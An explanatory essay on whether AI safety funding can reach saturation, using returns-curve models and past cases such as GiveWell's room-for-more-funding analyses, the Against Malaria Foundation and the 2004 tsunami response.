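# Can AI safety be over-funded? How the value of donations changes when many donors fund one problem

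## What it means for a problem to have enough money

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Donors fund a good part of it, and most of them give because they already think the danger is real, so they tend to fund the same problem. If everyone who comes to share their worry does the same, could AI safety receive so much money that more would no longer help?

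Whether AI safety can be over-funded was a mostly theoretical question until late 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the stock market. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that commitment at $112 billion at the listing price, but nobody knows how much of it will reach AI safety.

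Someone who calls a cause over-funded may mean that its next dollar would do more good elsewhere, would do nothing, or would do damage, or only that the cause cannot spend the money this year. Whether they are right depends on which of these they mean, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A donation to AI safety mostly buys people's time. It pays researchers who study why AI models behave as they do and how to test and control them, and it covers the computing power for their experiments. It supports training programmes in which newcomers work for a few months under someone experienced. It also pays policy staff who draft standards and advise legislators, and advocates who try to persuade voters and governments. These activities won't necessarily reach the point of having enough money equally quickly. A group with money can usually rent more computers within weeks,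 while a good research supervisor takes years to train.

### What the next dollar does

Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, while average value is all the good done so far divided by the dollars spent. If a charity's first $1 million vaccinates 10,000 children in a city and its second million vaccinates 2,000 in scattered villages, the average is 6,000 children per $1 million, but a donor considering a third million should expect 2,000 at best. Anyone who extrapolates from past averages will overstate what extra money can do, according to *Room for more funding*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where money or time does the most good).

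The vaccination example also shows diminishing returns: each further dollar tends to do a little less than the one before, because organisations that choose sensibly take their cheapest good opportunities first. Global health may soon provide a large real example. *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, an article on the new AI fortunes in the Slovene newspaper Delo, projects that the cost of saving one more child's life will rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of both global health and AI safety, considers this good news. The cost will rise because donors will already have paid for the cheaper remedies, such as mosquito nets before malaria vaccines. At $15,000 a life, the next dollar does a third of what it did at $5,000, but more children are alive than if the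 money had never come. A fall in marginal value therefore does not mean that earlier donations were wasted.

A returns curve plots total good against total funding, and its slope at any point is the marginal value of funding there. Nobody can observe the true curve. As Max Dalton points out in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017), donors work with models of it, and there are several competing formulas for its shape.

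Donors also need to consider what their money could do outside the field and how much other people are giving. The opportunity cost of a donation is the good the money would have done in its best alternative use. For example, $5,000 spent on an AI safety workshop can't be spent on mosquito nets. Opportunity cost gives each donor a funding bar, the least good per dollar that the donor will accept. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, as a lighthouse guides ships whose owners never contributed. Protection from a dangerous AI system would also be a public good. A donor who wants that protection gets as much of it from a stranger's dollar as from their own, and what their own dollar adds depends on how far other people's gifts have already moved the field along the curve.

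### Four conditions that people call over-funding

A donor with the next $10 million for a field could spend it there now, spend it on the best alternative, destroy it, or leave it in the bank for three years and then spend it there. Comparing the results of these choices distinguishes the four conditions.

Relative saturation is the level of funding at which marginal value has fallen to the donor's bar. Beyond that level, spending the $10 million in the field still does some good, but the best alternative would do more, and waiting three years would not change that. This is the mildest of the four conditions and almost certainly the most common.

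At absolute saturation, the marginal value of money is zero, so the donor's $10 million would achieve nothing. Dalton doubts that anyone thinks this literally describes a charity. It probably doesn't describe most charities, since some small use for money nearly always remains. But a narrower target can reach absolute saturation. For example, once an experiment has settled a question, paying to repeat it achieves nothing.

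Marginal value can also fall below zero, meaning that extra money does more harm than good. Dalton's essay leaves this case out of its standard model, arguing that extra funding does not normally reduce an organisation's impact. That seems fair for a charity that hands out nets, where the surplus at worst sits in a warehouse. It is harder to assume for AI safety, where a grant could pay for research that advances AI capabilities faster than safety, a clumsy campaign that turns legislators against the cause, or a salary that draws a good researcher away from a better project. Whether such losses would outweigh the gains from the same money is an empirical question that can't be settled by the shape of an assumed curve.

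In the remaining condition, a field temporarily has more money than its absorptive capacity, which is the amount it can spend well in a given period with the people, managers and equipment it can obtain. The $10 million then does little if the donor spends it now, but more than the best alternative if the donor waits. Time, hiring or a better supply of equipment removes the excess.

GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities and directs grants mainly to global health, has described such an excess in unusual detail. It compares programmes with cash gifts to poor households, and a programme rated "8x" does eight times as much good per dollar as its estimate for cash. In late 2021 its bar for funding was roughly 8x. GiveWell (2021) expected to have $560 million available that year and to find $450 million of grants it wanted to make. It held over the remaining $110 million,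 mainly because it had too few researchers to find good programmes, though it thought there were plenty. It forecast that the funding needs it identified would exceed its funds in 2023. Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs later* (2021) described a backlash from groups that worried about what donors would conclude from the decision.

The excess did go away, although not quite as planned. GiveWell had aimed to direct $1 billion a year by 2025 but directed $427 million that year (GiveWell, 2026). By July 2026, it was describing near-term needs far larger than the sums it expected to raise (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, GiveWell, 2026). Its 2021 diagnosis of a temporary excess therefore holds up fairly well, but a sceptic could not have checked it at the time. A temporary excess and relative saturation look alike in the year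 they occur, and only a forecast of what the money could do later distinguishes them.

### Room for more funding

GiveWell calls spare capacity "room for more funding", a term that donors in effective altruism have largely adopted. GiveWell took some years to pin the idea down. It recalled in *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* (2012) that it at first simply asked charities what they would do with more money, and the answers were not much use. In 2010, after long conversations with a charity named VillageReach, it began to work through scenarios, asking what activities a given amount would allow and what the next amount would add. By 2012, room for more funding was often the first thing it asked about a charity, partly because many of the programmes with the most convincing evidence already had all the money they needed from other funders.

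The definition has shifted over time, in a way that matters for anybody who wants to apply it to AI safety. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly* (2020) calculates room for more funding by subtraction: take the budget a charity would ideally like for the next three years and deduct the money it will probably have. A year later GiveWell was using a different sum, the total of all the opportunities it had found that met its bar. Its own illustration has three of them:

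- $5 million for malaria medicine in Chad, at 8x
- $5 million for malaria medicine in Burkina Faso, at 8x
- $20 million for cash transfers in Nigeria, at 1x

Room for more funding is $10 million with the bar at 8x and $30 million with the bar at 1x, even if conditions in Chad, Burkina Faso and Nigeria stay the same. A figure for room for more funding is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the bar used to calculate it.

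The related term "funding gap" means how much more money an organisation could receive before it had no room for more. Dalton distinguishes two versions. A strict funding gap is the distance to the funding level at which the returns curve goes flat, assuming there is one, and corresponds to absolute saturation. A relative funding gap is the distance to the level at which the donor's best alternative becomes a better use of money, and corresponds to relative saturation. The relative gap can therefore shrink without any change in the organisation, for example because another charity found a cheaper way to work. According to the EA Forum page, how steeply returns must decline before an organisation lacks room is a matter of definition.

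### GiveDirectly, a charity that could always spend more

GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, mostly in Africa, through mobile phones. It could use an enormous amount of money, but GiveWell has declined to count that capacity, which makes GiveDirectly a hard case for any loose claim that a problem has enough money.

GiveWell's 2020 review found that GiveDirectly planned to spend over $550 million in the next three years and would probably receive $150 million to $200 million. By the subtraction method, GiveDirectly had room for more than $350 million. In 2021, under the bar-based method with a bar well above 1x, GiveDirectly added nothing to GiveWell's total. GiveDirectly could have used the $110 million that GiveWell was then saving for later, but GiveWell expected to find programmes several times better within a few years.

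GiveDirectly is far from running out of poor households to give money to. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), the charity had sent large one-off transfers to about 406,000 households in five countries where some 18.6 million households live in extreme poverty. Sending $1,100 to each of the remaining households, with 15% of the budget going on costs, would take roughly $24 billion. Several obstacles make it hard to grow quickly. Local officials can withhold permission, and in parts of Kenya many people have at times refused to enrol. KSL reports that GiveDirectly spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for phones, at about $15 each, because a household without one cannot receive the transfer. GiveWell guessed in 2020 that difficulties like these would mostly delay the money, so they can cause a temporary excess but nothing close to absolute saturation.

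GiveWell removed GiveDirectly from its list of top charities in 2022 but stressed that its opinion of the charity had not changed. GiveDirectly replied, in *Giving directly still means giving well*, that GiveWell had sent it no marginal funding since 2015 anyway. Some readers disliked what the removal seemed to imply. *Should GiveWell still recommend GiveDirectly*, a post on the EA Forum, endorses the complaint that recommendations based on the money GiveWell expects to direct leave out the far larger sums that could help people in extreme poverty, and might discourage somebody with billions to give. GiveWell is still right that a donor with a limited sum should fund an 8x programme before a 1x one. But the complaint identifies a real danger in the vocabulary, because a stranger who hears that a cause has no room for more funding will think it cannot use more money, when the speaker may only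 mean that something else is a better use of it.

A charity's absence from a recommended list is even weaker evidence. *GWWC's Handling of Conflicting Funding Bars*, a post on how a donors' group treats evaluators that disagree, describes a deworming charity that GiveWell dropped from its top charities despite rating it at about 13x, comfortably over its bar. GiveWell wanted more certainty that the programmes on that list would have a substantial effect.

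The estimates also change. In 2024 GiveWell concluded that GiveDirectly's cash was three to four times as effective as it had thought, partly because recipients spend the money locally and their neighbours benefit. That was still only 30 to 40% as good as GiveWell's marginal grant. GiveWell had heavily discounted the main study of those local effects, and without the discount the figure would have been 4x to 6x. In November 2025 it made a grant to pilot variations on the cash programme. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) rates that grant at 4x to 6x against a bar of 6x, with much of the value coming from the chance to expand whatever works. Several hundred million dollars of room for funding therefore depends on a disputed estimate of how much recipients' spending benefits their neighbours.

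### Full organisations, full fields and promised money

GiveWell found that the Nurse-Family Partnership, an American programme in which nurses visit low-income first-time mothers, had no room for more funding in the short term. This finding was about one organisation, and more money could still have helped poor families in America. Similarly, in 2021 GiveWell had met the funding needs of the deworming groups it recommended, while by its own count over 500 million people still lived on less than $1.90 a day.

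A weak organisation will report a shortfall in nearly any field, so its shortfall is no evidence that the field can use more money well.

A field also includes organisations that do not exist yet and opportunities that nobody has looked for. GiveWell expected the room for more funding it had identified to grow from about $200 million in 2020 to $450 million in 2021, without drastically lowering its bar. It had more and better researchers, and it had begun to look for large programmes about as good as its top charities, not only better ones. GiveWell's *How We're Scaling Our Impact* (2026) describes paying small organisations to build the capacity to take larger grants later. Adding up the room for more funding at today's AI safety groups therefore gives a low estimate of what the field could eventually use. The estimate may not be so low for a single year, because a new organisation needs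 a founder and managers, and the most likely candidates already work at existing ones.

A pledge has no effect on a returns curve until someone spends the money. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report from late November, says that Anthropic's listing documents describe its founders' pledge as not legally binding, and that nobody has yet paid anything out. Many employees who intend to give cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Donors in this area have seen promises fail before. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recalls that non-profits counting on grants from the Future Fund, the giving arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, suffered when the fraud at FTX came out.

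Charities can also take time to use donations, so a large bank balance doesn't necessarily mean a charity has more money than it can handle. In April 2020 GiveDirectly had $126 million in the bank, but it had already committed all of it, mostly to households it had enrolled or was about to enrol.

### Two donors, one set of facts

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell work closely together and read much of the same evidence, but their funding bars differed in the summer of 2026. Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). On its scale, 1,000x means that each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is equivalent to buying a year of healthy life for every $100. Coefficient Giving estimated that this was roughly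 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell had just lowered its own bar from 8x to 6x.

If GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both rate a programme at 5x, it is past relative saturation by GiveWell's bar but still has room for funding by Coefficient Giving's. Neither is mistaken about the programme, and they agree about the nets, the villages and the number of children. Coefficient Giving still regards the difference between the bars as a loss, because moving money from grants at 4.5x to grants at 6x would do more good at no extra cost. It gave this as the main reason to send more money through GiveWell.

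A bar also moves with the donor's wealth. GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it, so the bar drops when more money comes in. It estimated that lowering the bar to 6x might allow about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it would not otherwise have made. Coefficient Giving's bar was around 1,000x in 2022–23, rose to roughly 2,100x as its assets shrank and it found better opportunities, and is now back to around 1,000x. A programme worth 1,500x would have fallen below the bar when it rose, but would clear it again now. Coefficient Giving lowered its bar largely because it expects much more money from other donors, though it warns that the money may never arrive. A pledge can therefore shift the saturation point before any of the money is spent.

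The same reasoning applies to AI safety, with wider differences. Suppose two donors agree that the next $1 million would employ five more researchers, and on how much those five would reduce the danger. One would otherwise buy mosquito nets. The other would otherwise endow a concert hall, which he considers a poor use of money. The first donor may reasonably say that AI safety has enough money, while the second may reasonably disagree. A donor who cares only about AI safety has an even lower bar, set only by what the same money could do for AI safety in a later year. If it could do nothing later, the bar is zero, and relative and absolute saturation are the same point for that donor.

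How much these differences matter depends on the shape of the returns curve. Dalton describes a curve with a sharp bend, where marginal value is high up to some level of funding and then drops steeply. Donors with quite different bars will all stop at the bend, so they can agree that the organisation is full. On a gently sloping curve, a small change in the bar moves the stopping point a long way. Coefficient Giving believes that GiveWell's curve is flatter than that of its other global health work, so it expects its funding for GiveWell to change more when its bar changes. It had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Seven months later, having halved its bar, it raised the figure to $1 billion.

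## How the value of another dollar falls as funding grows

To calculate how much money a problem can take before the value of another dollar falls to a given level, a donor needs a formula for the returns curve. Most proposed curves have one of four shapes.

| Curve | Total value | Marginal value | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | A·ln(1 + x/c) | A/(c + x) | A field with many unrelated problems, some far harder than others |
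| Power | k·x^(1−η)/(1−η), with η between 0 and 1 | k·x^(−η) | A field with a large supply of middling opportunities; perhaps a young field |
| S-shaped | B·x²/(c² + x²) | Rises until x is about 0.58c, then falls | A new organisation or campaign with start-up costs |
| Single step | 0 below the cost C, then B | Zero everywhere except at C | One indivisible purchase, or one vote to win |

In each formula, x is the money spent so far, c and C are fixed sums of money, and A, B and k set the amount of good at stake.

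The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly marginal value falls along a power curve. Each doubling of funding multiplies marginal value by 2^(−η). At η = 1, the power curve becomes the logarithmic one, and each doubling halves marginal value. Estimates of η vary widely. As the pseudonymous ABlank noted in *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used 0.375 for GiveWell in 2021 but later described its default for grantmaking as logarithmic. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, once guessed that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much. Dalton's essay for the Centre for Effective Altruism extends this guess to all scales, which gives an η of about 0.7, but Karnofsky offered it only as an intuition about the sums then in question.

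For marginal value to halve, funding must double on the logarithmic curve, grow 2.7-fold on Karnofsky's, and grow 6.3-fold on the curve for GiveWell. When Coefficient Giving halved its bar, its allocation to GiveWell grew 5.7-fold. This is close to the 6.3-fold growth on the GiveWell curve, but probably partly by luck, since the curve describes all of GiveWell's money and Coefficient Giving supplies only some of it.

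On the S-shaped curve, the value of another dollar rises before it falls. According to *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the EA Forum, a new media outlet may at first more than double its audience by less than doubling its effort, and later run short of people to reach. With B = 100 units of good and c = $10 million, the first $1 million achieves about 1 unit, while the first $10 million achieves 50. A donor who gives each dollar wherever that dollar does the most good would never start funding such a project. If the project is worth funding at all, the donor should fund it at least to the point where average good per dollar is highest, which is $10 million here. Low marginal value is therefore weak evidence of over-funding in a very small field, because marginal value is also low at the start of an S-shaped curve.

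Open Philanthropy has described a rule of equalising marginal returns across causes, which means moving money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. The rule works well when each extra dollar does less good than the one before, but when returns follow an S-shaped curve, where the value of an extra dollar rises before it falls, it can leave a donor with several partly funded projects.

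### Returns functions and funding gaps

Dalton calls formulas like these returns functions. A returns function shows how much good to expect at each level of funding, but it does not include a recommended level. The term "funding gap" implies a level at which donors should stop.

Dalton and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt prefer returns functions for most purposes. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017), they argue that thinking in terms of funding gaps makes returns seem to drop more suddenly than they do. Opportunities usually vary smoothly in quality. Even where there is a sharp drop, donors rarely know at what level of funding it comes, so the value they should expect from another dollar falls more gradually. A charity that can't expand its main programme this year can also keep the money for next year, or hire the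 people it needs to expand later.

If money that sits in one charity's account mainly frees later donors to support a second charity, it often makes sense to give to the second charity now. But that doesn't refute Dalton and Cotton-Barratt's claim about how steeply value falls at the first charity. A more serious objection is that an evaluator who has read a charity's budget may know quite well at what point the value of another dollar drops sharply, for example when the next purchase is a single large shipment.

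Funding gaps also make it easier for donors to divide their money between charities. If one charity reports a gap of $5 million and another a gap of $2 million, strangers can split their gifts five to two. Most of them would need a calculator to work out a split from two logarithmic curves.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose the projects in a field that do at least b units of good per $1 million can together absorb A/b million dollars, where A is a constant. If A = 100, projects that do at least 100 units of good per $1 million can absorb $1 million, those that do at least 10 units can absorb $10 million, and those that do at least 1 unit can absorb $100 million.

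If donors fund the best projects first, then after x dollars the last project funded has the b for which A/b = x, so the marginal value is A/x. Adding up A/x over all the dollars spent gives a total value of A·ln x plus a constant. Equal percentage increases in funding therefore do equal amounts of good. Going from $1 million to $10 million adds 230 units, and so does going from $10 million to $100 million.

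A/x is infinite when x is zero, which cannot be right for any real field. The formula in the table avoids this by adding c, an amount of funding below which the logarithmic pattern does not yet hold.

A different spread of projects gives a different curve. ABlank's post gives the general result that if the room at or above b is proportional to b^(−α), then marginal value is proportional to x^(−1/α), so η = 1/α. The logarithm is the case α = 1. With a larger α, the room grows faster as standards drop, so marginal value falls more slowly as funding grows.

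Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* offers a reason why a field's projects might roughly follow A/b. It assumes that the difficulty of problems ranges over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems in each tenfold band. Solving all the problems in one band costs ten times as much as solving all those in the band below. If hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, each band yields about the same benefit, so each tenfold increase in resources produces about the same amount of progress.

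In practice, researchers do not know which problems are best, so Cotton-Barratt tested whether the result depends on choosing well. He compared a field that always takes the best value first, one that takes the easiest problem first, and one that works on everything at once. All three give roughly logarithmic returns over a middle range. One of his spreadsheets models a field that works in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total work grows from 200 to 1,000 units, marginal value falls to about a quarter of its starting level, while a logarithmic curve would fall to a fifth. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value falls by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, that factor is 1.9, which is close to logarithmic.

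The approximation breaks down at both ends of a field's growth, since returns may be better than logarithmic early on and worse later. It also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others, because the curve then has a jump in it. Kokotajlo's (2020) "Heavy Tail Hypothesis" is that the chance of finding an extremely beneficial intervention declines only slowly as the benefit grows. Someone who strongly believes this about AI safety, and thinks one breakthrough would remove most of the danger, should use a curve closer to the single step, whose cost is unknown.

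### How good is the evidence for the shape?

Cotton-Barratt derived his "law of logarithmic returns" from theory, then found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed such a law in 1978 from observation. Rescher saw that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic. Approvals of new drugs in America show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that other causes may contribute. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. But AI safety is a young field, and if its returns follow a square root (η = 0.5), the value of another dollar falls much more slowly than donors expect if they assume logarithmic returns.

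Global health allows a more direct check, because people have estimated the cost-effectiveness of many interventions. Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, fitted 93 such estimates and found α = 1.11. ABlank's formula then gives an η of about 0.9, which is close to logarithmic. If I were a donor, I would not rely on this estimate much, mostly for reasons found in Dickens's own analysis. A log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail, fits the same data just as well. Errors in the estimates also distort α. If they are typically off by 100%, the true α is near 1.8 in Dickens's simulations, which lowers η to about 0.56. The derivation also requires a measure of how much money each intervention could absorb, which the data don't include.

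Many donors assume without noticing that value grows with the logarithm of funding. A common way to rank problems in effective altruism multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness. If neglectedness means one divided by the money already spent, and the other two factors stay constant, marginal value is inversely proportional to the money already spent, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* and *Concave and convex altruism* explain. The logarithm follows from these assumptions, so the derivation isn't evidence that returns are logarithmic. Dickens argued in 2016 that nobody could detect diminishing returns in animal advocacy or in work on existential risk. The EA Forum's reference page, *Diminishing returns*, describes it as unclear how much returns diminish in different areas.

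Quadrupling AI safety's funding would cut the value of the next dollar to a quarter of what it is now if total value grows with the logarithm of funding, and to half if it grows with the square root. No measurement so far shows which is right.

### Why marginal value does not simply run out

On both curves, A/x and k·x^(−η), the value of another dollar falls toward zero as funding x grows but always stays positive. A donor with a bar above zero will therefore eventually reach relative saturation, where another dollar is worth less than the bar. Neither curve reaches absolute saturation, where another dollar achieves nothing, so anyone who claims that a field has reached that point has to add a further assumption to the model.

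Another dollar could become worthless if a field has a finite list of useful projects. Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems is finished after roughly 2,600 units of work (his own total of 2,484 seems to leave out the last problem), and money beyond that buys nothing. He doubts that many real fields are like this, because research tends to raise new questions faster than it answers old ones.

The other candidate is a cost that grows with spending. Suppose a field's total value, with x in billions of dollars, is

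100·ln(1 + x/0.1) − 10x

so that every $1 billion does 10 units of harm alongside whatever good it does. Net marginal value is 100/(0.1 + x) − 10. It starts at 990 units per $1 billion, which makes the harm about 1% of the good done by the first dollars. For a donor whose bar is 50 units per $1 billion, relative saturation comes when 100/(0.1 + x) equals 60, at about $1.6 billion. Absolute saturation comes when it equals 10, at $9.9 billion.

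The $8.3 billion between these two points does about 96 units of good. The same money would do about 417 units if spent on an alternative that just meets the bar, provided that alternative could absorb it all. Past $9.9 billion, each additional dollar reduces the total good done, although the total stays positive until funding reaches about $65 billion.

Doubling the harm lowers the funding level at which absolute saturation occurs from $9.9 billion to $4.9 billion, but lowers the level for relative saturation only from $1.6 billion to $1.3 billion. The size of the harm therefore matters less to a donor with a high bar than to one who cares only about AI safety. The shape of the returns curve matters far more than the size of the harm. With square-root returns that start from the same slope, and the original harm, the value of another dollar falls to the bar at about $28 billion and to zero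 at about $1 trillion.

### How extra money could do harm

The 10 units of harm are an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one for AI safety. Donors can refuse a project they recognise as harmful and keep the money, so the harm term should cover only damage they fail to foresee or damage caused by the sheer amount of money available. Open Philanthropy has said that it considers the non-monetary costs of its grants, so the idea is familiar to at least one large funder.

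The most common of these drawbacks is that grants take up the time of senior people, who have to judge applications and supervise the beginners whom grants pay. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving had three people investigating technical AI safety grants, and it made more than $140 million of those grants that year. If a new project takes an experienced researcher away from a better one, the field loses the difference in value between the two. But money can also free up senior people's time. Dalton and Cotton-Barratt point out that an organisation's most valuable staff often do its fundraising, and they can do less of it when the organisation has reserves. Coefficient Giving had made only $40 million of technical grants in 2024, and its staff judged that impact per dollar stayed about the same as the team and the grants grew. A funder's opinion of its own grants is weak evidence, but it suggests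 that senior people could still judge and supervise more projects when grants were at $40 million.

Weak projects could do harm as well as waste money. For example, a badly designed test might miss that an AI model is dangerous, which would be worse than having no test if a regulator relied on the result. More money makes weak projects more likely because, as Cotton-Barratt told ABlank, there may be plenty of mediocre research to fund, "especially if you advertise that you're willing to pay for it". Effective altruism had some experience of this in early 2022. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes how the movement's mood shifted when money became plentiful, and cites a post from that April titled "The Vultures Are Circling". The post shows that people were worried, but it doesn't show that bad work misled anyone. Most weak research probably goes unread and wastes only money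 and researchers' time.

Damage to reputation depends on the source of money as well as the amount. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, groups that rely on wealth from Anthropic become less able to conclude that Anthropic should be constrained, even if the company behaves well. It compares this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. *We need unhobbled donors* reports that METR, which tests what AI models can do, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, though individual donors can support such groups without compromising their standing. This is also the best reply to the worry that more funding hurts the field's reputation, since another $100 million might make the field more independent if it came from many unconnected people, but less independent if it came from one AI fortune. The damage is therefore poorly described as a fixed amount per dollar.

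The concern that safety research speeds up capabilities is harder to dismiss, because customers also pay for models that do what people want. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped to develop it, and it later helped to turn language models into popular chatbots. Defenders reply that companies had strong reasons of their own to find such a method, and that a model which follows instructions is easier to control. Both sides can agree on this history and still disagree about how much sooner the products arrived and how much the lost time was worth. A grant to make models more useful to their operators carries more of this risk than a grant to draft safety standards, so a donor who worries about acceleration can fund different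 work before concluding that the field has too much money.

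## What happened in fields that received money quickly

Nobody can compare how AI safety would turn out under two levels of funding, so the closest substitute is to look at fields where a lot of money arrived within a few years and somebody concluded that it was too much, or soon would be. This has happened in disaster relief, mosquito nets, global health grants, medical research and aid to poor countries. Some of those conclusions have held up much better than others.

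### The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004

On 26 December 2004 a tsunami struck coasts around the Indian Ocean and left about two million people dead, injured or homeless. Within a year, donors outside the affected countries had given or pledged about $14 billion, including at least $5.5 billion from the general public. More than 40 aid organisations took part in a joint evaluation of the response, written by outside consultants. In the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition's *Funding the tsunami response* (2006), Michael Flint and Hugh Goyder ask whether there was too much money.

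Dividing the money that donors firmly committed after the Indian Ocean tsunami equally among the people directly affected gives about $5,500 each. *Joint evaluation of the international response to the Indian Ocean tsunami* (Telford, Cosgrave and Houghton, 2006) gives a figure of $7,100, apparently because it counts everything pledged. Aid for the 2004 floods in Bangladesh came to $3 per affected person.

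These figures depend heavily on who counts as affected. The Bangladesh figure covers 36 million people, but the floods damaged or destroyed only 1.2 million homes, and the same money comes to about $90 for each of those homes. The tsunami figure drops from $7,100 to about $1,300 if everyone who lived within a kilometre of the coast that was hit (10.4 million people) counts as affected. Much of the tsunami money was also meant for several years of rebuilding. The gap is still so wide that a dollar moved from the tsunami to Bangladesh would probably have done more good, which is evidence of relative but not absolute saturation.

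Flint and Goyder also report that foreign pledges and donations exceeded the tsunami's estimated economic cost of $9.3 billion. Pledges for recovery were larger than the assessed needs in Indonesia and Sri Lanka, although India and the Maldives faced shortfalls.

Their more useful conclusion for other fields is that the money and the pressure to spend it quickly exceeded what aid agencies and local governments could manage. Save the Children in the UK received almost as much from the public for the tsunami as it had raised in voluntary income in all of 2004. At least 202 non-governmental organisations received private donations, and some had never worked in an emergency before. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, managers had to spend time coordinating with each other instead of rebuilding. International agencies' high salaries drew skilled people away from local organisations. Some families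 got more goods than they could use and sold the surplus, while poor labourers in India got little because they had owned nothing for an agency to replace.

A week after the tsunami, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which provides emergency medical care, asked donors to stop restricting their gifts to tsunami relief. It had received about €40 million by then and thought this would cover its emergency work. According to MSF's *Asian tsunami three months financial overview*, gifts still reached about €100 million within three months, while its budget for the affected countries was €25.6 million. Local medical staff had already met many urgent needs, and MSF thought other organisations were better at reconstruction. It considered it unethical to expand its tsunami operations just because it had the money, when people in places such as Darfur were in immediate danger.

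MSF then asked its donors to lift the restriction, and most of those it reached agreed. MSF's *Post tsunami six months financial overview* reports that by then it could use 52% of the money in other emergencies and had refunded 1%. *Tsunami of aid* (Sibbald, 2005) reports that the Canadian branch needed only $400,000 for the tsunami, and that 90% of the donors it asked to support its general emergency fund instead said yes. MSF's surplus therefore did much good, including in Niger, where Telford and colleagues found that it paid for MSF's programme.

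Only two other agencies, Concern Worldwide and CARE International, signalled early that they had enough. Other agencies criticised such announcements for putting donations overall at risk. A donor therefore can't infer much from most recipients continuing to ask for money.

The main doubt about the evaluation is that nobody knows what a smaller sum would have achieved. Flint and Goyder had little direct evidence on effectiveness. They thought the emergency relief had worked and the reconstruction had gone less well, but agencies had neglected local people and coordinated badly in earlier disasters too. According to another of the coalition's studies, quoted by Telford and colleagues, the money deprived the aid industry of "its customary excuse for built-in systemic shortcomings". If so, a smaller budget would have hidden those faults without fixing them. The evaluators were also writing in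 2006, when governments had yet to commit 29% of what they had pledged, mostly money for reconstruction up to 2010, so some of the excess was temporary.

The tsunami does not seem to have drawn much money away from other disasters. Donors met 61% of the United Nations' emergency appeals for 2005, excluding the tsunami appeal, which was within the 59% to 76% range of the previous five years. But Telford and colleagues found that the tsunami took staff away from other emergencies.

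### The Against Malaria Foundation

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys mosquito nets treated with insecticide. In late 2011 GiveWell ranked AMF as the best charity it knew of, and over the next two years it tracked $10.6 million in donations made on its advice. AMF spent only about $1 million out of more than $12 million, according to Giving What We Can's *Thought the question of the most effective charity was settled?* (2013). In November 2013 GiveWell suspended its recommendation until AMF had committed most of the money it held.

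GiveWell explained the reasons in *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)* (2013), and they had little to do with any shortage of people who needed nets. AMF's largest distribution before the recommendation was 270,000 nets, carried out with a charity in Malawi. It now had enough money for about four million, too many for its old partners, so it had to negotiate with national governments. These governments could often turn instead to much larger funders, such as the Global Fund, which could pay for most or all of a country's nets. AMF also wanted detailed evidence that the nets reached people and was reluctant to pay for shipping or distribution. AMF replied that it could easily give away every net it could buy if it tolerated high rates of theft.

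GiveWell thought that a few million dollars more would make AMF's position worse, because AMF would have to find additional deals without becoming a more attractive partner. But GiveWell thought $30 million to $40 million might help, since AMF could then pay for a whole country's nets on its own. AMF's returns may therefore have been flat between the amounts it could spend through charities and the amounts that would interest a government. A donor who tests such a charity with a small gift and sees no effect could easily conclude, wrongly, that a much larger gift would also achieve nothing.

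Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away part of their income, kept AMF on its own list of recommended charities. According to its *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013), AMF was highly confident that it would allocate all its money within six months and wanted another $5 million for deals that needed a decision by the end of March 2014. Giving What We Can also thought a delay would do little harm, since nets that AMF bought later would do about as much good.

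GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed less than it appeared. In conversation, GiveWell told Giving What We Can that AMF would more likely than not spend everything within six months, and that giving to AMF was a defensible choice. GiveWell preferred to wait for the result, partly because of the incentives its recommendations create for charities. Giving What We Can suggested that donors could give to its trust immediately and ask the trust to hold the money until the spring.

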